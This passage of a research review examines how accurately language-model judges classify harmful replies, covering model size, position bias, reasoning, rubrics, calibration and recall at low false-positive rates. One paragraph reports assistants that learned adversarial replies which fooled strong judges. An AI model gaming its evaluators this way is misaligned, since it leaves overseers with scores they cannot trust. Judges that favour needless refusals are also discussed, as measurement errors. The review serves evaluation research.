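GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI model from 2024, while Claude Sonnet 5 is newer and more capable than both GPT-4o-mini and Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini leads Haiku by two points, or four replies, which could easily be luck. It leads Sonnet by 11 points, or 22 replies. The margin of error on that gap would be about 7 points even if the two judges never erred on the same reply, so the gap is probably real for replies sampled this way.

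The sampling is a bigger problem. To avoid a set dominated by safe replies, Kumar and colleagues drew 100 replies that GPT-4o-mini had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The human labels agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 99 of the replies it had called unsafe but only 87 of those it had called safe. If it flagged just 10% of replies as unsafe, as it did on average for the best-trained models in the study, those rates would give 88.2% agreement, not 93%.

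Reweighting could change the order of the models. Sonnet made 36 errors, but the paper doesn't report how many were among the replies that GPT-4o-mini had flagged. If 30 were among the flagged replies and 6 among those it had passed, then with 10% of replies flagged, Sonnet would agree with people 91.6% of the time and come out ahead. If most of the errors were instead among the passed replies, Sonnet's agreement would be lower than it is without reweighting.

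The labels may also reflect the study's own standard for a violation. The human labellers were among the study's authors. The study had used GPT-4o-mini to clean its training data and score its results, and all four judges received the rubric written for that work. One reply that the paper presents as a violation is a "malware-like" script with functions for listing and deleting files. A judge that knows a lot about malware might reasonably call that script harmless. Greater knowledge can therefore reduce agreement when the labels follow a broad rule, though it is unknown whether Sonnet's disagreements were of this kind.

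### Why would size help?

A larger model might judge harm better because it follows the answer format, is less swayed by the order of the replies, knows more about what is dangerous, or reads the conversation more carefully. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much more than others.

Format clearly matters for the smallest models. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters scored zero without solved examples. Random guessing would usually get something right, so the model probably wasn't producing usable labels. Solved examples helped at every size, but they show the model what counts as harmful as well as how to format its answer. The fixed answers of OpenAI's small graders also suggest that format matters. But format can't explain everything, because Yang and colleagues' judges beat chance on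 helpfulness using the same format, and Wu and Wei's probes improved with size even though they require no written answer.

Position bias has had the most direct test. Lee and colleagues' largest judge was the least sensitive to order, but it was judging summaries. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured position bias in safety comparisons, using 2,303 pairs of replies and a larger and a smaller judge from each of five model families. They ran two tests, each with an ideal score of zero. In the first, the two replies were identical, and the score is the net percentage of verdicts favouring one position. In the second, the replies came from two different models, and the score is how many points a model's win rate moved when its replies changed places.

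| Larger / smaller judge | Identical replies | Different replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B / 8B | 9 / 64 | 18 / 4 |
| Command R Plus / Command R | 0 / 36 | 13 / 0 |
| Mistral Large / Mistral 8x7B | 0 / 1 | 12 / 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet / Haiku | 1 / 11 | 16 / 29 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o-mini | 0 / 1 | 15 / 23 |

Larger judges were better at recognising when two replies were the same. But when the replies differed, which is the case that matters for training, the larger judge showed more position bias in three of the five model families. Reduced position bias is therefore a poor general explanation for why larger models judge harm more accurately. Larger judges weren't reliably less affected by superficial cues either. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of an otherwise unchanged reply, GPT-4o favoured the apologetic version by a net 83% and GPT-4o-mini by 76%.

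There is only indirect evidence on whether larger models judge harmfulness better because they know more. Wu and Wei's true and false statements differ only in a fact, such as which branch of the military someone served in, and probes on larger models separate them better. The same is plausibly true of facts about poisons or malware, but none of these studies isolates the effect of that knowledge. A direct test would be to give a small judge the relevant facts, such as that two cleaning products release a toxic gas when mixed, and check whether it becomes as accurate as a large one.

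The idea that larger models judge better because they read context better is also untested. *HaloGuard 2.0* finds that, on three benchmarks with labels for both, judging replies is harder than judging requests for models of the same size. This may be because a reply often makes sense only together with what came before it. But the two larger Qwen3Guard models tied on replies, where better reading of context should have helped the bigger one. Researchers could test this by keeping the final reply fixed, varying how far back in the conversation the decisive detail appears, and checking whether the gap between small and large judges widens with the distance.

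## Does step-by-step reasoning make the judgement more accurate?

A developer can have the judge reason before it answers, which uses more computation without requiring a larger model. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that this significantly improved their larger judges, though they may have changed the model as well as the method. Later studies compared the same model with and without reasoning. They mostly found small gains in judging harm, and sometimes losses, while reasoning greatly improved judgements about maths and code. The large gains on moderation tasks come from tests where the judge had to apply unfamiliar rules.

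### Google's labelling experiments

Lee and colleagues tested prompts on their largest PaLM 2 model, using 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The harmless dialogues came from Anthropic's public collection, in which people had marked the safer reply. The researchers gave the model each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. Some prompts contained a short question, while others contained detailed instructions like those given to human raters.

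| Prompt | Solved examples | Agreement on harm, no reasoning | Agreement on harm, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Short | 1 | 71.7% | not reported |
| Short | 2 | 72.1% | not reported |
| Detailed | 0 | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| Detailed | 2 | 71.6% | 69.2% |

Reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 points with the short prompt and made no difference with the detailed one. When the detailed prompt included solved examples, reasoning lowered agreement by 1.6 points in one test and 2.4 in another. The best prompt had two solved examples and no reasoning, and Lee and colleagues used it to label the data for their harmless assistant.

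With about 3,500 pairs, a 1.2-point gain is just outside the margin of error if the two prompts disagreed on 10% of pairs, but inside it if they disagreed on 15%. The 2.4-point loss would be outside the margin in both cases.

Solved examples raised agreement only on harm. On the other two tasks they mostly lowered it, perhaps because the judge already understood those tasks, as Lee and colleagues suggest. The wording of the harm prompt may be another reason. It tells the judge to choose the most harmful reply but ends with "Preferred Response=", which a judge could take to mean the safer reply. The solved examples clear this up. In one, the "preferred" reply explains how to embezzle. If the prompts without examples used the same words, some of the benefit came from explaining the answer format rather than harm. The same confusion could have hurt the reasoning prompts, since an explanation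 that praises the safer reply would push the judge toward the wrong number. But it can't fully explain their lower agreement, because solved examples should have fixed the problem there too, and agreement fell further when the researchers added them.

Noise in the human labels would also hide some of the benefit of reasoning. Suppose a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random. A judge with true accuracy a then agrees with the labels at a rate of

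a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e),

so any real improvement in a shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e). With a fifth of the labels wrong, a two-point improvement would look like 1.2 points. These labels probably are noisy: a small preference model trained on human labels from the same collection agreed with held-out ones only 72.1% of the time. Random noise can't turn a gain into a loss, however.

The explanations were also short by current standards. On summaries they averaged 61 tokens, or a couple of sentences.

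Lee and colleagues compared three model sizes on judging summaries, and agreement rose from 62.7% for the smallest model to 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. Because the task was judging summaries, the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning helps smaller models judge harm.

### Averaging several chains

Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five chains of reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered agreement on summaries, from 78.0% with a single chain to between 72.8% and 76.2% with sixteen.

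The two results may not conflict, because Lee and colleagues changed both the number of chains and the temperature. They generated the single chain at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, and the sixteen at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, where it picks more randomly. Agreement fell steadily as the temperature rose, but going from four chains to sixteen changed it by no more than 0.4 points. The drop in agreement therefore probably came from the temperature. In one published example, the model mixed up which summary mentioned a cat's diagnosis at temperature 1.0 but not at temperature 0. The experiment lacks a single chain at temperature 1.0 for comparison. If that chain had scored 70%, averaging would have helped.

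*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested voting, which combines several verdicts, on safety comparisons. Three small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family judged the comparisons without reasoning, apparently at a fixed temperature. Voting tripled the computation and raised their accuracy by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 points.

Sampling a model's reasoning several times seldom changes its verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) resampled the reasoning of a trained harm classifier and took the majority verdict, which changed the outcome on 5.08% of inputs. Even if every change had corrected an error, accuracy would have risen by only about five percentage points.

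### Thinking compared with a rubric

Jayarao and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how reasoning affects judgements of harm. They used Qwen 3 models, whose thinking mode can be turned off, so they could change only the reasoning and keep the model and prompt the same. The models judged the 740 pairs in the Safety section of RewardBench, a public test for judges in which each item pairs a better reply with a worse one. In most of these pairs, the better reply refuses a dangerous or offensive request. In about a third, the request only sounds dangerous, like a question about how to kill a computer process, and the better reply answers it. The researchers showed each pair in both orders.

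| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, no reasoning | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Safety, thinking | 48.1% | 71.7% | 87.7% |
| Safety, seven solved examples | 58.0% | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| Safety, sample answer from a stronger model | 49.7% | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Safety, rubric | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% |
| Maths and code, no reasoning | 51.5% | 65.8% | 77.1% |
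| Maths and code, thinking | 70.3% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

Step-by-step reasoning barely changed accuracy on safety in the two smaller models and raised it by 3.5 points in the largest. On maths and code, it raised accuracy by 19 to 21 points at every model size.

The 3.5-point gain is probably real. Thinking corrected 6.2% of the largest model's safety verdicts and turned 2.7% from right to wrong. With 740 pairs, the margin of error on the gain is about two points. On a sample of a multilingual version of the test, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 78.6% to 83.0%, with gains in 22 of 23 languages. The languages share translated items, so these gains are far from independent.

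Much of the gain may come from reduced position bias. When the two replies in a safety pair were swapped, the model picked the same reply 88.9% of the time without thinking and 93.4% with thinking. A judge that changes its choice after a swap is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets half credit for that pair. If the model judged all the newly consistent pairs correctly, its score would rise by about 2.2 points, though this estimate is rough because the consistency test used only a sample of RewardBench. Lee and colleagues may have seen so little benefit from reasoning partly because they averaged both orders before scoring, which already removes much of the position bias.

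The rubric did much better than thinking in the two larger models and used less computation. In the largest model, it took 26% more computation than the plain prompt, while thinking took 50% more. But Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the test, and these rubrics contained part of the answer. The rubric for dangerous requests specified refusal as the correct behaviour, and the one for requests that only sound dangerous included a penalty for unnecessary refusals. The hard part of these items is deciding whether a request deserves a refusal, and once that is decided, the judge often only has to notice which reply refuses. A developer labelling new conversations wouldn't know which rubric to attach and would need a general one, which would probably score below 95.3%.

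Comparing thinking with solved examples is fairer, unless the examples also came from the matching subset. Seven solved examples raised accuracy by 7.5 to 10.2 points, more than thinking did at any model size, but required about eight times as much computation.

The smallest model scored close to chance with every method except solved examples. Its rubric score of 44.0% is partly due to format errors, as 5.8% of its answers contained no usable verdict. Excluding those answers, it would still score below 50%.

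Jayarao and colleagues never combined a rubric with thinking, so their results don't show whether a judge with both would be more accurate than one with the rubric alone.

### Rules and reasoning together

Lee and colleagues' experiment includes a weak version of that test, because it compared a short prompt with one that gave the judge more detailed instructions. The detailed instructions alone raised agreement on harm from 69.4% to 70.1%, and adding step-by-step reasoning to them made no difference.

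*YuFeng-XGuard* reports very different results. It compared Qwen 3 models with thinking on and off, with new moderation rules in the prompt. One test added rules for an online shop, such as a ban on items that infringe intellectual property. The other widened or narrowed existing categories of harm.

| Judge | New shop rules (F1) | Changed categories (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 49 | 7 |
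| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 81 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 95 | 77 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, no thinking | 91 | 75 |

On the shop rules, Qwen3-8B missed 68% of violations without step-by-step reasoning and 14% with it, and almost never raised a false alarm either way. Reasoning had a far larger effect here than any study has found on ordinary harm comparisons.

In the categories that changed, the scores with thinking, 71 and 77, are modest, because a judge that flagged everything would score 67 if half of the items were violations. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B seems to have flagged nearly everything, since it caught 95% of violations but only half of the items it flagged were violations. The smaller model rose from 7 to 71 mostly because it had flagged so little without thinking.

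Both tests always included the rules, so they can only measure how much reasoning helps a judge that already has them. The shop test also had little to do with danger. Still, the large gain from reasoning in that test makes it risky to conclude from RewardBench that reasoning doesn't help a judge with a good rubric.

YuFeng-XGuard, in the last row of the table, gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the verdict. It nearly matched Qwen3-8B with thinking on the shop rules and slightly outperformed it on the changed categories. Its developers had trained it on many examples in which the rules changed and the correct verdict changed with them. With suitable training, a model can evidently learn to apply a new rule without writing out the steps.

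### Judges trained to reason

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train judges to reason. In *J1* (2025), a typical example, the judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict, and training reinforces reasoning that leads to the labelled answer. This method doesn't need written examples of reasoning for the judge to copy. In general tests of judging, J1 outperformed models that had learned from such examples.

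In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether passages of web text were safe. The model reasoned briefly before each verdict and received a reward of 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Its average score on held-out passages began near chance and levelled off at 0.94 after about 100 training steps. Its ability to judge the quality of text was still improving when training ended at 500 steps.

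It's unclear how much of the rise to 0.94 came from reasoning, because the same training also taught the judge the definition of "safe" used in the labels. A larger Llama model produced those labels, and the researchers kept only passages that it labelled the same way all eight times. The judge therefore learned to agree with another model on clear cases, which is easier than agreeing with people on borderline ones.

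*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges on a mix of reasoning, code and safety tasks. When comparing two replies, its 4-billion-parameter judge scored 88.9% on RewardBench's Safety section and its 8-billion-parameter judge scored 89.0%. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored nearly as high, 87.7%, with step-by-step reasoning but without this training, although the two studies may have handled the order of replies differently. The trained judges were less accurate when they scored each reply separately, at 82.9% and 84.9%.

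To isolate the effect of reasoning, Na trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 labelled conversations. One learned to write its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Averaged over tests of requests, replies and refusals, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na trained each version three times, and scores varied by up to about 0.4 points between runs, so the two are effectively tied. GuardReasoner, a published classifier, used the same data and added a stage of preference training. It scored 82.05, so reasoning and preference training together added at most 0.63 points over the version without reasoning.

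*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also held the base model and training data constant, but reports that reasoning helped, especially on harder tests. Its reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Such explanations contain more information about the standard for harmfulness than bare labels do, so the smaller model could have improved by training on them, even if reasoning before each verdict didn't help. Training a model on the explanations and then having it give verdicts without reasoning would test this.

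How the model learns to reason also seems to matter. *ThinkingGuard* (2026) is a classifier for images and text that detects hazards that arise from a combination of things, such as a heater left next to a curtain. The untrained model was right 67.0% of the time, and training it to imitate written reasoning raised this to only 68.3%. A version with more of the training, but without a stage that refines individual reasoning steps, reached 75.6%, and the full version scored higher. Na tested only imitation, so reinforcement learning might have produced a larger gain on the same data.

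Training against reasoning judges can also produce better assistants, though the evidence is not specific to harm. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that assistants trained against reasoning judges scored highly with a stronger reference judge, while those trained against ordinary judges did not. But the successful assistants had learned to write adversarial replies that also misled other strong judges, so their high scores partly reflect skill at fooling judges. The reasoning judges worked well only when their training included the reference judge's reasoning.

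### Why do harm judgements gain so little?

One explanation is that judging harm depends more on knowing the labellers' standard than on deduction. Na gives a formal version of this point. Let X be the conversation, Y the correct label and R the judge's reasoning. The judge writes R from X alone, so anyone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y by reading R. In the notation of information theory,

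I(Y; R | X) = 0.

Reasoning may still make the answer easier to work out from X, as written steps do in long multiplication. But it can't show the model whether the labellers counted an evasive reply as a fault, which a rubric or solved examples can.

Jayarao and colleagues' results fit this well. On maths and code, thinking corrected about 90% of the mistakes that the largest model made without it. On safety, thinking corrected 39%, and the model was wrong both with and without thinking on 9.6% of verdicts. With the rubric, the model was wrong on 4.7%, so the rubric must have fixed at least half of those errors. The rubrics gave hints, so a general rubric would probably fix a smaller fraction.

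This explanation does not fully account for the shop-rules result, where Qwen3-8B had the standard in its prompt and still missed two thirds of violations until it reasoned. Reasoning also seems to help a judge apply a rule when the rule is new. This may be why Bai and colleagues saw a clear gain in 2022, since the prompts in their training pipeline stated a principle and included worked reasoning. Lee and colleagues' detailed prompt is a counterexample if its instructions spelled out a standard of harm.

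Another possibility is that small models write poor reasoning, which would explain why there was no safety gain below 4 billion parameters and why Bai and colleagues found a benefit only in larger models. But the two smallest Qwen 3 models gained 19 and 21 points on maths and code, so their reasoning was good enough for those problems. Size also doesn't guarantee a benefit. Google's largest PaLM 2 model gained at most 1.2 points on harm, and on the shop rules the 8-billion-parameter model gained more than the 32-billion-parameter one.

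Small models may still be bad at reasoning about harm in particular. A researcher could test this by giving the 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoning written by a much larger one. If its verdicts improved, its own reasoning had been making them worse. None of these studies included that test or the strongest models of late 2026, which may reason about harm much better.

The reasoning may also just justify a verdict that the judge has already reached. Na found signs of this in the internal activity of a trained classifier. A probe fitted to the model's state at the moment of the verdict gave "harmful" a probability of about 0.67, and nearly the same probability near the start of the reasoning. Verdicts also rarely change under resampling, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that relies on its reasoning could still reach the same verdict every time. Na's finding that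 training with reasoning worked no better than training without it is more convincing.

Training probably encouraged this behaviour. The reasoning examples in Na's data all supported the correct label, so none began with a wrong impression and then overturned it. Qwen 3's thinking mode had more effect, reversing 8.9% of the largest model's safety verdicts, and more than two thirds of those reversals were corrections. Some would have happened anyway, because both modes pick tokens partly at random, but chance alone would not produce such a high share of corrections.

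Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar pattern in how models respond to requests themselves, though this bears only indirectly on how they judge someone else's reply. A probe of the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. The researchers also cut the thinking off after its first fifth and sampled eight final answers. Disagreement among the answers, measured as 4q(1 − q) where q is the share of refusals, averaged below 0.2 in all four models, on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. Turning thinking on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, thinking made three models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth more likely to refuse both.

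## What does reasoning do to a judge's confidence?

Reasoning can make a judge far more confident even when it barely changes how often the judge is right. Bai and colleagues saw this in 2022 with a 52-billion-parameter judge. When it answered directly, the judge was reasonably well calibrated, so its probabilities on the HHH comparisons roughly matched how often it was right. Soft labels, which keep those probabilities, led to much better results than hard labels. But when the judge reasoned first, nearly all its probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1.

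A judge's accuracy can improve while its probabilities get worse. Suppose one judge gives every verdict a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time, while another gives every verdict 99% and is right 82% of the time. The average squared difference between probability and outcome (lower is better) is 0.16 for the first judge and 0.18 for the second, which scores worse because it is nearly certain even when it is wrong.

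Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o on general chat questions in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The model picked the reply that people preferred 87.3% of the time with reasoning and 85.9% without, but reasoning also raised its squared error from 0.101 to 0.136. The accuracy figures cover only questions on which the human raters agreed. The squared error also covers questions on which they split, where near-certain verdicts especially increase it.

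### What clamping does to the labels

Bai and colleagues clamped the extreme probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20–80% slightly improved results, and 40–60% improved them further. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers based these comparisons on their impressions of the assistants' responses and published no scores for the different ranges.

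The effect on the preference model is easy to calculate. Let d be the score of the favoured reply minus the score of the other one, and let p be the target probability. The loss for a soft label is

loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is smallest when σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The size of this gap matters in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which usually penalises the assistant for drifting away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal assistant's odds of writing the favoured reply rather than the other are e^(d/β) times the starting model's. The last column below uses β = 1, and a smaller β would make every entry larger.

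| Target for the favoured reply | Score gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 |
| 100% (hard label) | no finite limit | no finite limit |

Clamping to 40–60% therefore shrinks the gap for a 99% verdict from 4.60 to 0.41. It also removes nearly all the information about how close the comparison was, since verdicts at 70% and 99% both become 60%. When almost all probabilities start near 0 or 1, the clamped labels are close to hard labels with a much smaller gap. Their advantage probably came from the smaller gap, not from better information about each pair.

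A smaller gap limits the damage from repeated mistakes. If a judge erred at random on a fifth of similar pairs, even hard labels would average out to 80%, and the preference model would learn a gap of 1.39. But judges often make the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, such as always preferring a refusal to a harmless answer. The preference model would then learn a gap of 4.60 in the wrong direction from labels at 99%, and clamping would reduce it to 0.41. Clamping weakens correct labels equally, so a 60% target understates the reliability of a judge that is right 80% of the time.

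There are less crude ways to soften the labels. Bai and colleagues noted that sampling several chains of reasoning per pair would give soft labels, but would take several times as much computation. A developer could also fit a correction to some human-labelled examples. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) multiplies the judge's log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. If those numbers were 0.3 and 0, 99% confidence would become 80% and 90% would become 66%, so the labels would still reflect how certain the judge was.

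A fitted correction may work less well on new material. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied theirs to two judges that marked solutions to maths problems, both built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. When the judges scored a model in training, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.141 for the judge that used ordinary token probabilities and 0.074 for the one with a specially trained output layer. Even the better judge was overconfident on hard problems, where it gave solutions an average 28% probability of being correct and 17% were. Nobody seems to have run the same test on harm verdicts.

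### Catching harm with few false alarms

Overconfidence causes a different problem when a judge screens content. Most traffic is harmless, so even a modest false positive rate (the share of safe items that the judge flags) produces many false alarms. Developers therefore often fix this rate at a low level, such as 1%, and measure recall, the share of harmful items that the judge still catches. The judge assigns each item a probability of harm, and researchers raise the threshold until at most 1% of safe items lie above it, then calculate the share of harmful items above it.

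In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges this way at Apple. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the data behind GuardReasoner. Five were general models that reasoned only when prompted, and three had built-in reasoning, which the researchers could switch off by inserting an empty reasoning block. With and without reasoning, they read the verdict from the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". They used nine test sets, four of users' requests and five of replies. The table gives averages weighted by set size.

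| Judge | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
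| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Reasoning improved average accuracy in seven of the nine judges but lowered average recall in all nine, by about 2 to 26 points. The fine-tuned classifier's recall fell on all five sets of replies, for example from 30.7% to 8.4% on BeaverTails and from 21.2% to zero on HarmBench.

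Suppose that 10,000 of a million items are harmful. With reasoning and the usual 50% threshold, the fine-tuned classifier would catch about 7,700 of them but also flag about 151,000 safe ones. Limiting false positives to 1% of safe items would cut the false alarms to 9,900, but the classifier would catch only about 1,400 harmful items. Without reasoning, it would catch 4,000 with the same number of false alarms.

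The prompt also affects the result. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to state its confidence along with its verdict. This doubled its recall based on token probabilities to 16.8% when it used reasoning. Recall without reasoning hardly changed and was still much higher, at 30.6%.

### Why confident mistakes are hard to filter out

Without reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier's probabilities of harm mostly lay between 30% and 70%. With reasoning, most fell below 10% or above 90%, including those for items it got wrong. This shift toward the extremes can reduce recall, as a hypothetical example with 100 harmful and 100 safe replies shows.

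Suppose two judges estimate the probability that each of 200 replies is harmful, and 100 of the replies are. The first judge reasons step by step and gives 99% to 80 harmful replies and 3 safe ones, and 1% to the rest. With a 50% threshold, it classifies 177 replies correctly. To flag at most 1% of the safe replies, the threshold must exclude at least two of those three. But they have the same score as the 80 harmful replies, so the judge would then catch no harmful replies. The second judge answers directly and scores 80 harmful replies and 10 safe ones above 50%, so it classifies only 170 correctly at that threshold. But if all the safe replies score below 65% and 45 harmful ones score above it, a 65% threshold catches 45% of the harmful replies and flags no safe ones.

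As Na points out, extreme probabilities alone don't lower recall at a fixed false positive rate, because that recall depends only on the order of the scores. Reasoning must therefore have made the order worse or created ties at the top. It made the order worse overall in seven of Apple's nine judges. The fine-tuned classifier scored a random harmful item above a random safe one 88.4% of the time without reasoning and 85.5% with it, even though reasoning raised its accuracy by 3.7 points. That accuracy gain must have come from where the scores fell relative to the 50% threshold, and a developer might have got much of it by moving the threshold instead.

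Chegini and colleagues tested when the confidence appears by cutting the reasoning off after each token, adding the opening of the final answer and measuring the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless request, the probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average across safe items that ended with an "Unsafe" verdict also rose steadily toward 100% in all three models for which the researchers plotted safety results. This average exaggerates the effect because it excludes safe items on which the probability stayed low.

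When Llama 8B answered directly, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453, most of which the model had also flagged when answering directly. But the remaining false alarms now had very high scores, which matters more than their number when the false-alarm limit is 1%.

Na found that a probe's reading of "harmful" stayed flat throughout the reasoning. Despite the apparent conflict, this and Chegini and colleagues' finding could both be true, because a model could lean toward a verdict early and become more certain of it as it writes. Na's probe tested whether the model's internal state already pointed toward the verdict, while Chegini and colleagues measured the probability of the answer itself, and only on mistakes. Na also found that a reasoning classifier had 10.1% recall at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 44.8%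 for a smaller classifier trained only on labels. Those two models have different designs, so Apple's comparison of the same model in two modes is better evidence about reasoning.

### Exceptions and doubts

Reasoning improved recall on some sets. K2-Think caught 40.9% of harmful requests on AegisSafetyTest with reasoning and 28.4% without. On the XSTest replies, its recall was 92.3% with reasoning and 91.0% without, a difference too small to mean much. Qwen2.5 14B had higher recall with reasoning on three sets, including HarmBench, where recall rose from 13.2% to 28.9%.

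Reasoning can help under a strict limit on false alarms if the judge raises very few to begin with. Chegini and colleagues also had the judges check whether answers matched a source document. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B with reasoning raised false alarms on 2.4% of correct answers at the usual threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1%, its recall was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. On the safety sets, its false alarm rate with reasoning averaged 17.3% at the usual threshold, so a 1% limit allowed only a small fraction of its confident mistakes.

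Wrong labels may account for some of the lost recall. Suppose that 2% of the replies labelled safe are actually harmful. A perfect judge that gave every harmful reply the same score would have zero recall at 1% false positives, because any threshold that caught the harmful replies would also flag the mislabelled ones, for a false positive rate of 2%. If the same judge spread its scores out, about half of the mislabelled replies could fall below the threshold, and recall would be about 50%. A judge could therefore have lower recall because it was certain, even when it was right. Checking the highest-scoring replies labelled safe by hand would show how much of the effect comes from wrong labels.

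The threshold can also depend on very few replies. In a set with 300 safe replies, a 1% false positive rate means that three are wrongly flagged as harmful. On XSTest, QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning was 25.6% at a 1% false positive rate and 92.3% at 3%. The averages over nine sets are more reliable than single-set results like these, and reasoning shifts them in the same direction for every judge.

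### Attempts to restore the lost recall

Chegini and colleagues averaged the probabilities a model gave with and without reasoning. On document checking, the average usually matched or beat the better mode. On the safety sets, they tabulated results for the five general models. Averaging brought recall to within about 3 points of the level without reasoning, slightly above it in three models and below it in two. Accuracy was higher than without reasoning in four of the five. Averaging therefore keeps much of what each mode does well, but the developer still has to run the model with reasoning.

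Judges were also told to answer "Unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure. On ToxicChat, a set of user requests, requiring 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Recall was still better overall without reasoning.

Another option is to have the model output its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In QwQ-32B, this reversed the effect of reasoning, with average recall rising from 10.0% without reasoning to 15.5% with it. But both figures are below those for token probabilities, and recall was zero with and without reasoning on three of the five sets of replies. Models tend to output the same few numbers, so many items share a score and no threshold can separate them.

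Newer models may be better at stating their confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested judges on summaries, factual accuracy and helpfulness. In recent GPT models, stated confidence held up better than token probabilities as the task became more subjective. Prompts that asked for reasoning and warned the judge about overconfidence reduced calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on factual accuracy. This suggests that reasoning doesn't always make a judge overconfident, though the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the warning. Hsiao didn't test judgments of harm or measure recall at low false positive rates. Stated confidence may still be the only practical choice for some judges, because Claude models have never returned token probabilities to developers and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

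### Using the whole range of scores

Reasoning also makes a judge's probabilities less spread out across the possible scores when it grades each reply on a scale. Wang and colleagues asked four models to rate replies from 1 to 9, then compared the most likely score with the mean of all nine scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives each of two replies a 60% chance of a 7. The remaining 40% is on 8 for the first reply and on 4 for the second. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 5.8.

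Across all the tests and prompt formats, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Reasoning reduces the information that the mean captures, because it narrows the spread of the judge's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

Of these tests, only the 740 pairs in RewardBench's Safety section concern harm. These are the accuracies when each judge rated the two replies in a pair separately.

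| Judge | Most likely score, no reasoning | Mean score, no reasoning | Most likely score, with reasoning | Mean score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 73.4% | 76.6% | 65.9% | 65.7% |

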